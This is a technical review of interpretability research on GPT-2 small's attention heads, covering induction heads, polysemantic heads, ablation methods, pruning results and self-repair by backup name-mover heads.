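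Heads 5.1 and 5.5 each have a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the strongest example for 5.1's feature, number 19293, four tokens in a row match an earlier passage. In most of the examples for 5.5's feature, number 35744, only the current token matches. Neuronpedia's automated label for feature 19293 is about "housing and architecture" and doesn't mention induction. A labeller that looks only at the words where the feature is active is unlikely to find this pattern, because it depends on a match between two passages.

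Kissane and colleagues tested the idea in four ways without SAEs. They first built sequences of random tokens in which the repeated prefix had a chosen length, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that should come next. Head 5.1 averaged less than 0.3 with a short prefix and more than 0.7 with a long one. Head 5.5 already averaged about 0.7 with a short prefix and rose much less.

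The heads' outputs followed the same pattern. As the prefix grew beyond one token, head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's logit increased sharply, while head 5.5's stayed fairly constant.

Next, they took a random sample of the training text and kept the places where either head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to a token other than its default at the start. In these cases 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction and 5.5 mostly short-prefix induction. Other thresholds gave broadly the same result.

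In the last test, the researchers altered real examples of long-prefix induction. In a passage of the form A B C ... A B, they replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5's average attention to C was still 0.43, so the altered text was not too strange for induction.

This distinction makes sense of several earlier results. Head 5.1 scores very high on repeated random blocks because nearly every matching prefix there is long. It is absent from the name circuit, where "After John" and "store, John" have only one matching token in a row. It appears in the greater-than circuit, where "the year 17" occurs twice, giving three matching tokens in a row. Neither study set out to vary the prefix, but the long-prefix account would predict both results.

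The evidence is stronger on when head 5.1 attends than on how much that attention affects the model's predictions. In the final test, the researchers changed the text and measured attention, but they did not ablate the head to see whether predictions after long prefixes worsen more than others. They also did not measure how much of the head's total effect on ordinary text comes from long-prefix induction, so the evidence for 5.1 falls short of the standard that head 10.7 meets.

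The comparison also doesn't fully explain why the model has so many induction heads. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and others on a two-layer model in which both induction heads responded to long prefixes, so induction heads don't always divide the work this way. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the same model, Kissane and colleagues saw signs of both kinds of induction head. They did not compare heads 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 in the same detail. The label "non-standard induction" for 7.2 might refer to something like "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches features instead of exact tokens. Anthropic researchers describe this on Transformer Circuits Thread, but they observed it in a different model.

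## Heads with more than one role, and whether the head is the right unit

The survey of features identified more precise roles for heads 5.1 and 5.5, but for most heads the top ten features had little in common. From this, Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. If so, a list that gives each head one role would misdescribe at least 130 of the 144.

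### Where the 90% comes from

Krzyzanowski sorted the heads into four groups according to how well their ten features fitted together.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 | Part of the 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% | No |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% | Yes |
| Two clear themes | 4 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% | Yes |

The 90% figure includes the 130 heads in all rows below the first. If the eight near misses were classed as having one role, the figure would fall to 122 heads, or 85%.

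Those eight probably include the model's two clearest duplicate-token heads. Nine of the ten features for head 0.5 respond to repeated tokens, as do eight of the ten for head 3.0. It seems too strict to call 0.5 polysemantic because of one feature.

It is not entirely certain which heads make up the 14. Kissane and colleagues star 11 heads in their table: 1.5, 2.9, 3.2, 4.11, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10, 8.1, 9.0, 9.9 and 10.10. Krzyzanowski's original table, in which a star means that all ten features share a theme, also has stars for 2.3 and 4.7. Together the tables star 13 heads, one fewer than the total.

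The list is a poor guide to which heads researchers understand. robertzk names nine heads whose features match roles known from earlier research, but only four of them (4.11, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) have stars. At most one of the other five can be the missing candidate. One of those five is head 10.7, which has one main role across the whole training distribution, according to McDougall and colleagues. Head 4.7 has a star, although its duplicate-token label has little support from attention tests.

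### What ten features can show

Kissane and colleagues argue that ten features that fit a single role are only weak evidence that a head has just that role, while one that doesn't fit is enough to dispute it. They therefore describe their figure as a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads.

The survey's labels are right about the ten features they fit, but ten features can miss a head's second role. Suppose that 80% of a head's features share a theme and the rest belong to a second role. Ten features drawn at random would all share the main theme about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), or 35% of the time if the theme covered 90% of the features. The survey did not choose its ten at random, which probably makes a second role even easier to miss, because a role that the head shares with its neighbours would tend to rank too low to be included.

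The other half of the argument, that a feature that doesn't fit counts against a single role, is less secure, because the feature may not be real or the person reading it may have misunderstood it. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may have learned misleading features, and that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction. When they sampled features at random, about 20% had no clear interpretation. If a head with one role had uninterpretable features at that rate, and each counted as an exception, all ten of its features would fit only 11% of the time. The 90% could therefore be too high as well as too low, so it isn't strictly a lower bound.

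### How broad can a role be?

Head 5.10 shows a different problem. All ten of its features track the context and raise the logits of words related to it. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated to one another, but Kissane and colleagues note that one could equally call it a "context" head with a single role.

The survey doesn't seem to have applied this distinction consistently. Head 9.0 has a star, but its features concern what is happening to time, where someone should focus, and what people do with their eyes. These have no more in common than the contexts of head 5.10, and only a heading as broad as "specific abstract concepts" covers them all.

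The same difficulty arose in a purely numerical census of a larger model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their attention in four novels. Oskin excluded attention to default tokens, such as the first, and divided the rest among 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed, and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's main operation accounted for only 23% of its remaining attention.

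When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure only because the categories changed. Several of the 12 operations differ only in distance, such as 9 to 16 tokens back and 17 to 64 tokens back, so a head whose attention fades gradually with distance will count as mixing them. This mixing is weak evidence that the head has several roles.

A percentage of polysemantic heads means little without a rule for when two behaviours count as one. For example, much of what head 9.9 does with people's names, letters and companies could count as the single role of copying, but the head has at least three roles if copying each kind of item counts separately.

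### Testing head 10.2 without features

Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, by experiment. Its top features suggested two unrelated behaviours, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing web addresses, so they built a set of prompts for each. In the first set, a noun and a digit appear, then filler text, then the same noun, and the model has to repeat the digit. The second set consists of shortened Twitter links that end in a random string of characters.

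They then zero-ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10 and measured the change in loss. Ablating 10.2 had the largest effect on both sets of prompts. No model can predict a random string, so on the second set the head presumably helps the model detect that the text is inside a link and give ordinary words a low probability.

This is good evidence that head 10.2 contributes to two quite different tasks, and the evidence doesn't depend on the SAEs. It doesn't show how the head does either task, and zero ablation can cause damage unrelated to a head's function. Head 10.2 is also a backup name mover. Copying a digit and copying a name could be the same role, but completing a web address would be hard to count as part of that role.

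No similar experiment exists for the other heads in the 90%. The test makes it more believable that unrelated features reflect unrelated roles, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Two heads in a larger model

The features that a head writes don't explain why it attends where it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied both what heads write and why they attend where they do in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model made by Anthropic. Two of the heads it examined show what better evidence for several roles, or for one, would look like.

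Earlier work had found that the first of these heads, in an early layer, helps to track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on general text, it also attends between the parts of years and of long words. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. In long words, it attends from "ability" to "interpret", for example. These three behaviours account for most of the examples they looked at.

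To see whether the head itself treats the three cases differently, Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. This is stronger evidence than a list of themes because it comes from the head's activity, not from a person's sense of which topics belong together. However, Luger and colleagues can't explain why the head attends strongly within years only from 1000 to 1986.

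The second head came from a study of multiple-choice questions, where it picks out the correct answer. The general texts on which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active when the model was about to name a speaker in a dialogue or give the sentiment of a passage. The features differed each time, but in every example they examined, the head attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant.

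For the second head, the plots showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights bring them close together. When they did the same for the years behaviour of the first head, the nearby features were all about years. Their best guess is that the second head has a single role, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe the role precisely enough to test it.

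This affects how we read the survey of GPT-2 small. Someone who judged the second head by ten of its output features might well find an answer letter, a speaker's name and a sentiment label, and class the head as mixed. Krzyzanowski could recognise the varied features of induction heads as one role because induction was already familiar. A single role based on an unfamiliar rule would have been harder to recognise. Nobody has reported trying the key-weight test on head 5.10, but it could also help there. If the head's key weights bring unrelated contexts close together, "context head" would be a fair description of one role.

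In the same study, an apparent exception to a third head's usual behaviour turned out to follow the same rule. When a sentence lists five cities as belonging to one country but only four do, this head attends from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. In one ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh, which would seem unrelated to someone reading only the words. But the passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

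### One role spread over several heads

A head can have several roles without help from other heads. Its output can vary in 64 directions, so head 10.2 could represent digits along some of them and web addresses along others, and later layers could distinguish the two. Luger and colleagues point out that a single MLP neuron can't do this. It writes along only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

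One role can also be divided among several heads. Researchers often call this attention-head superposition, by analogy with the way models pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions, but their definitions differ. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) applies the term to any layer whose basic units of attention don't correspond one to one with its heads, either because one unit spans several heads or because one head contains several units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a layer that spreads a set of computations across a smaller number of heads.

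The survey of GPT-2 small would tend to miss such roles. One possible example is the layer 2 feature for people's names, which draws on heads 2.2, 2.4 and 2.9.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the clearest example of heads sharing a role, in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input and removing any combination of the others has little effect on the output. In the layer they studied most closely, every query and key piece spanned more than one head.

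One head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so an ordinary attention test would label it the layer's previous-token head. But a single query piece and a single key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had much of it. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to read mostly different information from these tokens, perhaps because together they can carry more information than a single head could, though the evidence for this is weak.

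Something similar might explain why GPT-2 small has no natural cut-off for previous-token heads. Four of the ten highest scorers (3.2, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8) are in layer 3, and they could be parts of one mechanism rather than four separate heads with the same job. This is only a possibility, because the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied encodes position differently. Other researchers have applied an earlier version of the method to one layer of GPT-2 small, but they did not check whether the pieces survive the most damaging removals.

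Luger and colleagues want an example of superposition in which a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. This is not quite the same as heads sharing a role, and they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that about 25% of its learned units draw on several heads. That suggests sharing is common, but the units come from a trained replacement for the attention layer, which could itself account for some of the sharing.

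### Smaller units than heads

Kadem and Zheng give a practical reason to study units smaller than heads. Ablating a head with several roles disrupts all of them, so the result shows that the head matters but not which role is responsible. They consider separating the roles an open problem that seems to get worse as models grow.

SAE features are the most developed alternative to heads as the unit, but they can divide a head's work too finely. Head 1.6 of the two-layer model GELU-2L is an induction head, and 450 of the features that depend mainly on it passed an automated test for induction. A list of features would replace the single label "induction head" with hundreds of entries.

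Later methods are also meant to account for attention. One design described on Transformer Circuits Thread gives each feature its own attention pattern by mixing the patterns of the layer's original heads in fixed proportions, such as most of one head's pattern and a little of another's. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the method behind the 25% figure, instead learns new attention patterns. Luger and colleagues object that in both methods, as in SAEs, each feature can write along only one direction. Induction and succession need many directions because their output changes with the token, so these methods also split them into many features.

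Another approach is to divide up a head's existing weights, as Merullo and colleagues did for the name circuit using singular value decomposition. *Beyond Components* (2025) extends the technique to query-key circuits, output-value circuits and MLPs, and reports that name mover 9.6 contains separate directions for "semantic separation", "entity salience" and "sequence initialization". These labels are too vague to predict much about the head's behaviour. The method also requires the directions to be perpendicular, although the head's real roles may not correspond to perpendicular directions.

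A count of the pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues is more informative about the model than a count of learned features, which depends largely on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the method still used between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, a relative of SAEs, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

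### Why researchers still study heads

Luger and colleagues agree that the head is probably not the ideal unit, but they still use it as a stand-in because nobody yet knows what the ideal unit looks like. They expect it to resemble a head. In their view, a good method would divide the line-width head into three units and leave the answer-selection head as one. One could demonstrate this convincingly by building three small heads, each with one of the line-width head's behaviours, and showing that together they reproduce the original's output. They hope someone will do this, but it is still only a proposal.

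Heads have practical advantages too. The model's architecture fixes their boundaries, so two groups that study head 9.1 are studying the same component, which isn't true of two groups that train different SAEs. Researchers can also remove a head exactly, whereas replacing a layer with its SAE features introduces reconstruction errors. In GPT-2 small, these are large enough to disturb the name task in half of the layers.

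Some roles fit mostly within one head. Induction is the usual example, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* treats it as an open question why a single head can do most of induction while other roles are spread across heads. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression accounts for most of head 10.7's direct effect, which would be very unlikely if heads were arbitrary bundles of unrelated functions.

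One way to study a head with several roles is to examine each role as thoroughly as McDougall and colleagues examined copy suppression, then measure how much of the head's effect the roles explain together. Head 10.2 would be a natural place to start because two of its roles are already known: copying digits and completing web addresses. Nobody has measured how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from these roles.

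## Removing heads: how much each one matters and how many can be pruned

It is much easier to measure how much a head matters, by ablating it, than to explain what it does.

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, zero-ablated all 144 heads one at a time and measured the model's average surprisal on "The Money Box", a 41-sentence story by Hans Christian Andersen. The surprisal of a word with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Ryu calls the average "perplexity", but perplexity normally means 2 raised to that power. The intact model averaged 5.47 bits, an ordinary perplexity of about 44. For 95% of the heads, removal changed the average by less than 0.1 bits, or about 7% in ordinary perplexity.

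Head 0.10 was an outlier. Removing it raised the average loss to 7.27 bits per token, a perplexity of about 154. In the name circuit, 0.10 is a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, but that role can't explain why removing it raised the loss so much on a fairy tale.

### Heads that attend to plausible nouns

Ryu mainly asked whether some heads respond to nouns and verbs that make sense together, using sentences from a reading experiment with people. In one, Sue remembers the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered. "Plate" is the object of "shattered", and "cup" is a distractor, a noun that fits the verb but isn't its object. Other versions use things that can't shatter, replacing "plate" with "letter" or "cup" with "tie".

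GPT-2 small's surprisal at "shattered" was 4.81 bits higher when the object was implausible. People also took longer to read the verb in that case, and GPT-2 small matched their overall pattern better than BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT did.

To find the heads involved, Ryu measured how often each head gave more attention from the verb to the plausible noun than to the implausible one. Heads qualified if they did so more than 70% of the time for both objects and distractors. Ryu reports 18 qualifying heads but lists 19. The best were 1.6 and 5.10, at 95%. The others were 0.1, 0.5, 0.10, 1.5 and 1.11 in the first two layers, 3.0, 4.3, 4.4, 4.10, 5.11 and 6.6 in the middle layers, and 7.1, 7.9, 8.3, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 in later layers.

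Several of these heads have other labels that might explain the result. Head 5.10 is the "context" head, whose features all raise the logits of related words. Heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 respond to repeated tokens and, to varying degrees, to tokens with similar embeddings. They may favour "plate" over "letter" only because its embedding is closer to that of "shattered".

Ryu then removed heads and measured how much plausibility still affected surprisal at the verb.

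| Heads removed | Effect of an implausible object (bits) | Effect of an implausible distractor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 |
| 0.10 only | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| All the plausibility heads | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 18 random heads (average of 100 sets) | 2.40 | 1.70 |

With all the plausibility heads removed, neither effect was statistically significant. Ryu concludes that these heads contribute collectively but very unequally. But for objects, head 0.10 accounts for most of the drop, and the further fall from 1.29 to 0.77 is within the margin of error, as is the fall from 1.40 to 0.71 for distractors. The random sets are also an unfair comparison, because a random set of 18 heads includes 0.10 only one time in eight.

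Removing head 0.10 caused a much larger drop than removing 1.6 or 5.10, the heads that best detect plausible pairs, even though 0.10 was not especially good at picking out plausible nouns. But this test was unlikely to show that the best detectors matter most, because the model predicts "shattered" from the position of the previous word, "accidentally". Attention from "shattered" itself comes too late to affect that prediction.

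### How the replacement changes the result

Ryu's results all depend on zero ablation, which also removes a head's average output. Balogh removed four induction heads together, once with zero ablation and once with mean ablation. Zero ablation raised perplexity by 151.5% on sentences with a repeated word and by 212.2% on sentences without one. Mean ablation raised it by 1.5% on sentences with a repeated word and lowered it by 0.1% on the others. Nearly all the damage from zero ablation therefore came from losing the heads' average output rather than what they had detected in a particular sentence.

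The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion. Zero-ablating heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with a repeat and lowered it by 0.3% on the others, which makes the heads look like pure repeat detectors. With mean ablation, the same heads mattered slightly more on sentences without a repeat.

Head 0.10 may likewise matter mostly because of its average output. Balogh also zero-ablated random control heads from the same layers, but the results varied too much between selections to interpret. Mean ablation of the controls gave stable results. Some of the selections may have included 0.10, though Balogh doesn't list the control heads.

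Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm a model's predictions. Deletion removes the information that the head carried, and this is the effect researchers usually want to measure. Spoofing introduces false information. For example, a model might have to choose between two answers when only one head carries the information that separates them. Without that information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the replacement comes from a text with the other answer, the model may give the right answer a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, and all of the loss above 0.69 nats is due to spoofing.

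Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the head's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_a(x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the model's prediction on text $x$, $\pi_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. Li and Janson usually start $a$ at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that doesn't depend on the input can do less harm than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less harm than the best one. Resample ablation averages the harm over many replacements, and that average can't be lower than the harm from the best constant.

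The comparison of methods used the name task and covered GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The reference method replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rest of the model still receives most of its usual input, so this replacement should cause relatively little spoofing.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with the reference |
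|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

A typical component therefore appears nine times as important with zero ablation as with optimal ablation. Zero ablation also ranks components differently, and its rank correlation with the reference is much lower than that of the other methods (1 would mean the same order). The reference is imperfect, however, because its outputs still carry some information about the original sentence.

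The choice of replacement also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson used an algorithm to search for sets of connections that reproduce the model's predictions on the name task. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the one Wang and colleagues found by hand had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one had a divergence 84% to 85% lower. The hand-built circuit therefore looks much better under optimal ablation. But a constant tuned to the task is a lenient substitute, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally rely on.

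### How many heads can go?

Early work on other models suggested that many heads were unnecessary. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed up to 20% of the heads from a translation model and up to 40% from a version of BERT without noticeably reducing performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Each of those models performed a single task, whereas GPT-2 small predicts many kinds of text.

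Even the smallest cuts made GPT-2 small's predictions worse. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) removed the lowest-scoring heads in each layer and measured perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Perplexity rose from 28.4 to 30.1 at the 5% level, 31.6 at 10% and 33.4 at 20%. Removing 20% of heads at random raised it to about 38.0.

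The percentages are approximate because each layer has only 12 heads. The 5% level removes one head from every layer, or 8% of the total, and the 20% level removes two or three from each.

Bouchaffra ranked the heads using an approximation to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result:

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

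$H_i$ is the entropy of the positions that head $i$ attends to most, which measures how much they vary across 500 problems. $I(i;j)$ is the information that head $i$'s positions share with those of head $j$, another head in the same layer.

This is a questionable measure of importance. It doesn't involve the model's predictions, and a head scores higher if it duplicates what another head does. The sample of 500 problems is also too small. It limits an estimated entropy to $\ln 500$, or 6.215 nats, and the shared information between pairs of heads in layer 0 runs from about 5.4 to 6.2, so most of these heads must be close to the limit and hard to distinguish. Removing heads by this ranking still worked better than random removal at the 20% level, but random removal sometimes did better at rates up to about 12%.

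Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, made much larger cuts, removing either the heads with the smallest query weights or a random selection, without retraining the model. They measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and accuracy on the name and greater-than tasks.

| Heads removed | Perplexity | Name task | Greater-than |
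|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.54 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| 30%, smallest query weights | 23.37 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 50%, smallest query weights | 41.24 | 45.7% | 53.5% |
| 70%, smallest query weights | 83.79 | 47.9% | 17.7% |
| 30%, random | 140.10 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 50%, random | 140.65 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| 70%, random | 538.39 | 41.6% | 8.2% |

Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest query weights doubled perplexity on children's stories, a small increase compared with random removal. But accuracy on the name task fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The removed heads include ten of the 26 in the name circuit. With 50% of heads removed, the regular, negative and backup name movers no longer contributed directly to the answer. Perplexity on children's stories is therefore a poor guide to which specific abilities a pruned model has kept.

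The results of random pruning may depend heavily on a few heads. Perplexity is almost the same at 30% and 50%, possibly because both selections removed the same few critical heads, perhaps including head 0.10. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used only one random seed, so a different selection might give very different figures.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also showed that a head can stop working correctly even when it isn't pruned. In another test, they kept every head but removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights. The model then preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time, much less often than if it had guessed. Name mover 9.6 gave 0.65 of its attention to the repeated name and only 0.05 to the right one. It could still copy a name, but the damaged residual stream directed it to the wrong one. The researchers attribute the failure to the loss of the largest neurons, although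 their stated method removes the smallest.

Their results for individual heads on the greater-than task are harder to use because they attribute a six-head circuit to Hanna and colleagues, but only two of its heads, 0.1 and 9.1, are in the circuit Hanna and colleagues described.

These two pruning studies provide no evidence that GPT-2 small has many unused heads. They also don't establish the maximum number that could be removed, because neither study searched for the least damaging set of heads to prune or retrained the model after pruning.

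### The disagreement over head 0.1

Bouchaffra gives head 0.1 the lowest score in layer 0 and removes it at every level of pruning. But Balogh found that removing it raised perplexity by up to 5.6%, the most of the four heads in the repeated-token study.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bouchaffra did not rank the heads by removing them. Bouchaffra's closest result is at the 5% level, where removing head 0.1 along with 11 other heads raised perplexity by 6%. Balogh's figure for removing 0.1 alone is only slightly lower. It is equivalent to 0.08 bits, so by Ryu's measure 0.1 would be among the 95% of heads whose removal barely changes the model's predictions.

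Balogh's and Bouchaffra's results can't be compared exactly, because Balogh used short constructed sentences and Bouchaffra used mathematics problems. Bouchaffra also says that removing a head sets its output to "a fixed baseline" but doesn't give the value.

Head 0.1's low score may partly reflect where it attends, since on random tokens it gives most of its attention to the current token. A head that always attended to the current token would produce the same sequence of positions for every text of a given length, so it would score low no matter how much removing it hurt the model's predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because head 0.3 gives the current token even more attention and Bouchaffra doesn't single that head out.

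The importance of head 0.1 also varies greatly between tasks, as Lan and colleagues found with number words and numerals, so a single rank can't represent it.

### Do the same heads matter after retraining?

Training starts from random weights, so training the same architecture again produces a different set of heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how similar these sets are by training 26 kinds of model several times each. They trained the GPT-2 small architecture five times with each of two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust weights during training. They did not use OpenAI's original model.

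For each head $h$ in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. They then averaged this best similarity over the other copies:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\overline{\cos}\big(A_h,\,A^{(n)}_{h'}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $A_h$ is the head's attention pattern, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity averaged over the prompts. A head scores 1 if every other copy has a head with identical patterns.

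Heads in the middle layers were the least stable and differed most from other heads in the same layer. In an eight-layer model, the average stability score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered the scores. AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights small, raised them in deeper models with almost no effect on perplexity.

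These scores may overstate how often a head's role recurs. Many of GPT-2 small's heads attend mainly to the first token, and two such heads could have similar patterns even if they did different things with the rest of their attention. The measure also doesn't include what the heads write to the residual stream.

Bali and colleagues zero-ablated heads and compared the rise in perplexity with each head's stability across copies of the model. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, which gives some reason to doubt that the most important late heads reappear in each copy. But the correlations were small and noisy, and zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance. The study also doesn't show whether particular roles, such as copy suppression, reappear.

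### What low importance says about function

A head can have a clear function and still make little difference to average performance. Head 10.7 is the best-explained head in the model, but removing its direct effect raises average surprisal on web text by only about 0.015 bits. This is partly because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.

Other functions are useful only occasionally. If a head lowers surprisal by 2 bits on one token in every thousand, removing it raises average surprisal by 0.002 bits. A test on a fairy tale could easily miss head 10.2's role in completing web addresses. Other heads may also compensate for the one removed, which hides its normal contribution.

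For these reasons, a small effect is weak evidence against a proposed role. When Balogh mean-ablated head 3.0, perplexity fell by 0.2% on sentences with a repeated word and by 0.5% on sentences without one. Balogh took this to support the view that 3.0 attends broadly to earlier text and adds little that other heads don't. But the result is equally compatible with 3.0 being a duplicate-token head whose function other heads can also perform, and 3.0 does help the model identify the repeated name on the name task.

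A large effect doesn't identify a head's function either. On web text, head 0.10 often attends to the current token, so it may help convert each token's embedding into a form that later layers can use. That would explain why removing it does so much damage, but Ryu did not test this. Mean-ablating 0.10 on ordinary text would at least show whether the model depends on what the head computes for each token or only on its average output.

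## Heads that take over when others are removed

Removing a head may change little because other parts of the model make up for the loss. Suppose head P adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0. Head B adds nothing while P is working, but 1.8 once P is removed. Removing P alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, and removing B alone has no effect. Removing both lowers it by 2.0. Someone who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters much, even though P normally supplies two thirds of the logit difference.

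Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation by comparing the change in the output with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For head P, self-repair is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8. In experiments that resample-ablated single heads in several model families, self-repair was common in later layers on ordinary text, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An ablation result therefore can't be corrected by a fixed percentage.

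### When the name movers go

The best-studied case in GPT-2 small is the name task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated the three name movers together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.30. Removing all 11 heads lowered it by 1.30, 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects (0.67). For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects.

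The direct contributions show where the compensation comes from.

| Source | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight backups' contribution roughly triples, but their gain of 1.11 is slightly less than the 1.17 gained by the other 133 heads. Even with all 11 heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so the backups are only part of the explanation.

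Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond when the name movers are removed. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and an earlier layer than 10.0, so they receive the same input and produce the same output whether or not the name movers are working. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues didn't require a head's effect to grow after the removal, so a head that had been contributing all along could qualify.

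The backup heads, as a group, respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average damage from also removing a backup head rose at every step, from 0.047 to 0.104.

### How the model compensates

One mechanism is reduced suppression. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers no longer raise that name's logit. McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and summed the resulting changes in the direct contributions of all later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of this self-repair. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 10.7 even began to favour the right name, possibly because it had started to suppress "John" instead.

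As the weights indicated, backup heads, unlike negative heads, attend less to a name that a name mover has written. Without the name mover, they attend to the name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues ranked how strongly a later head would attend to a name when a name mover had written that name, compared with when it had written one of 140 others. The median rank was 1, the strongest attention, for both negative heads, but between 136 and 141 for backups 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2. The pattern was weaker for 10.1 and 11.9.

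It is still unclear what the backups detect. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", by deleting it from the change in the backups' queries. Most of the backups responded much as before.

The final layer normalisation also compensates, without any head or neuron changing what it does. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

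$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

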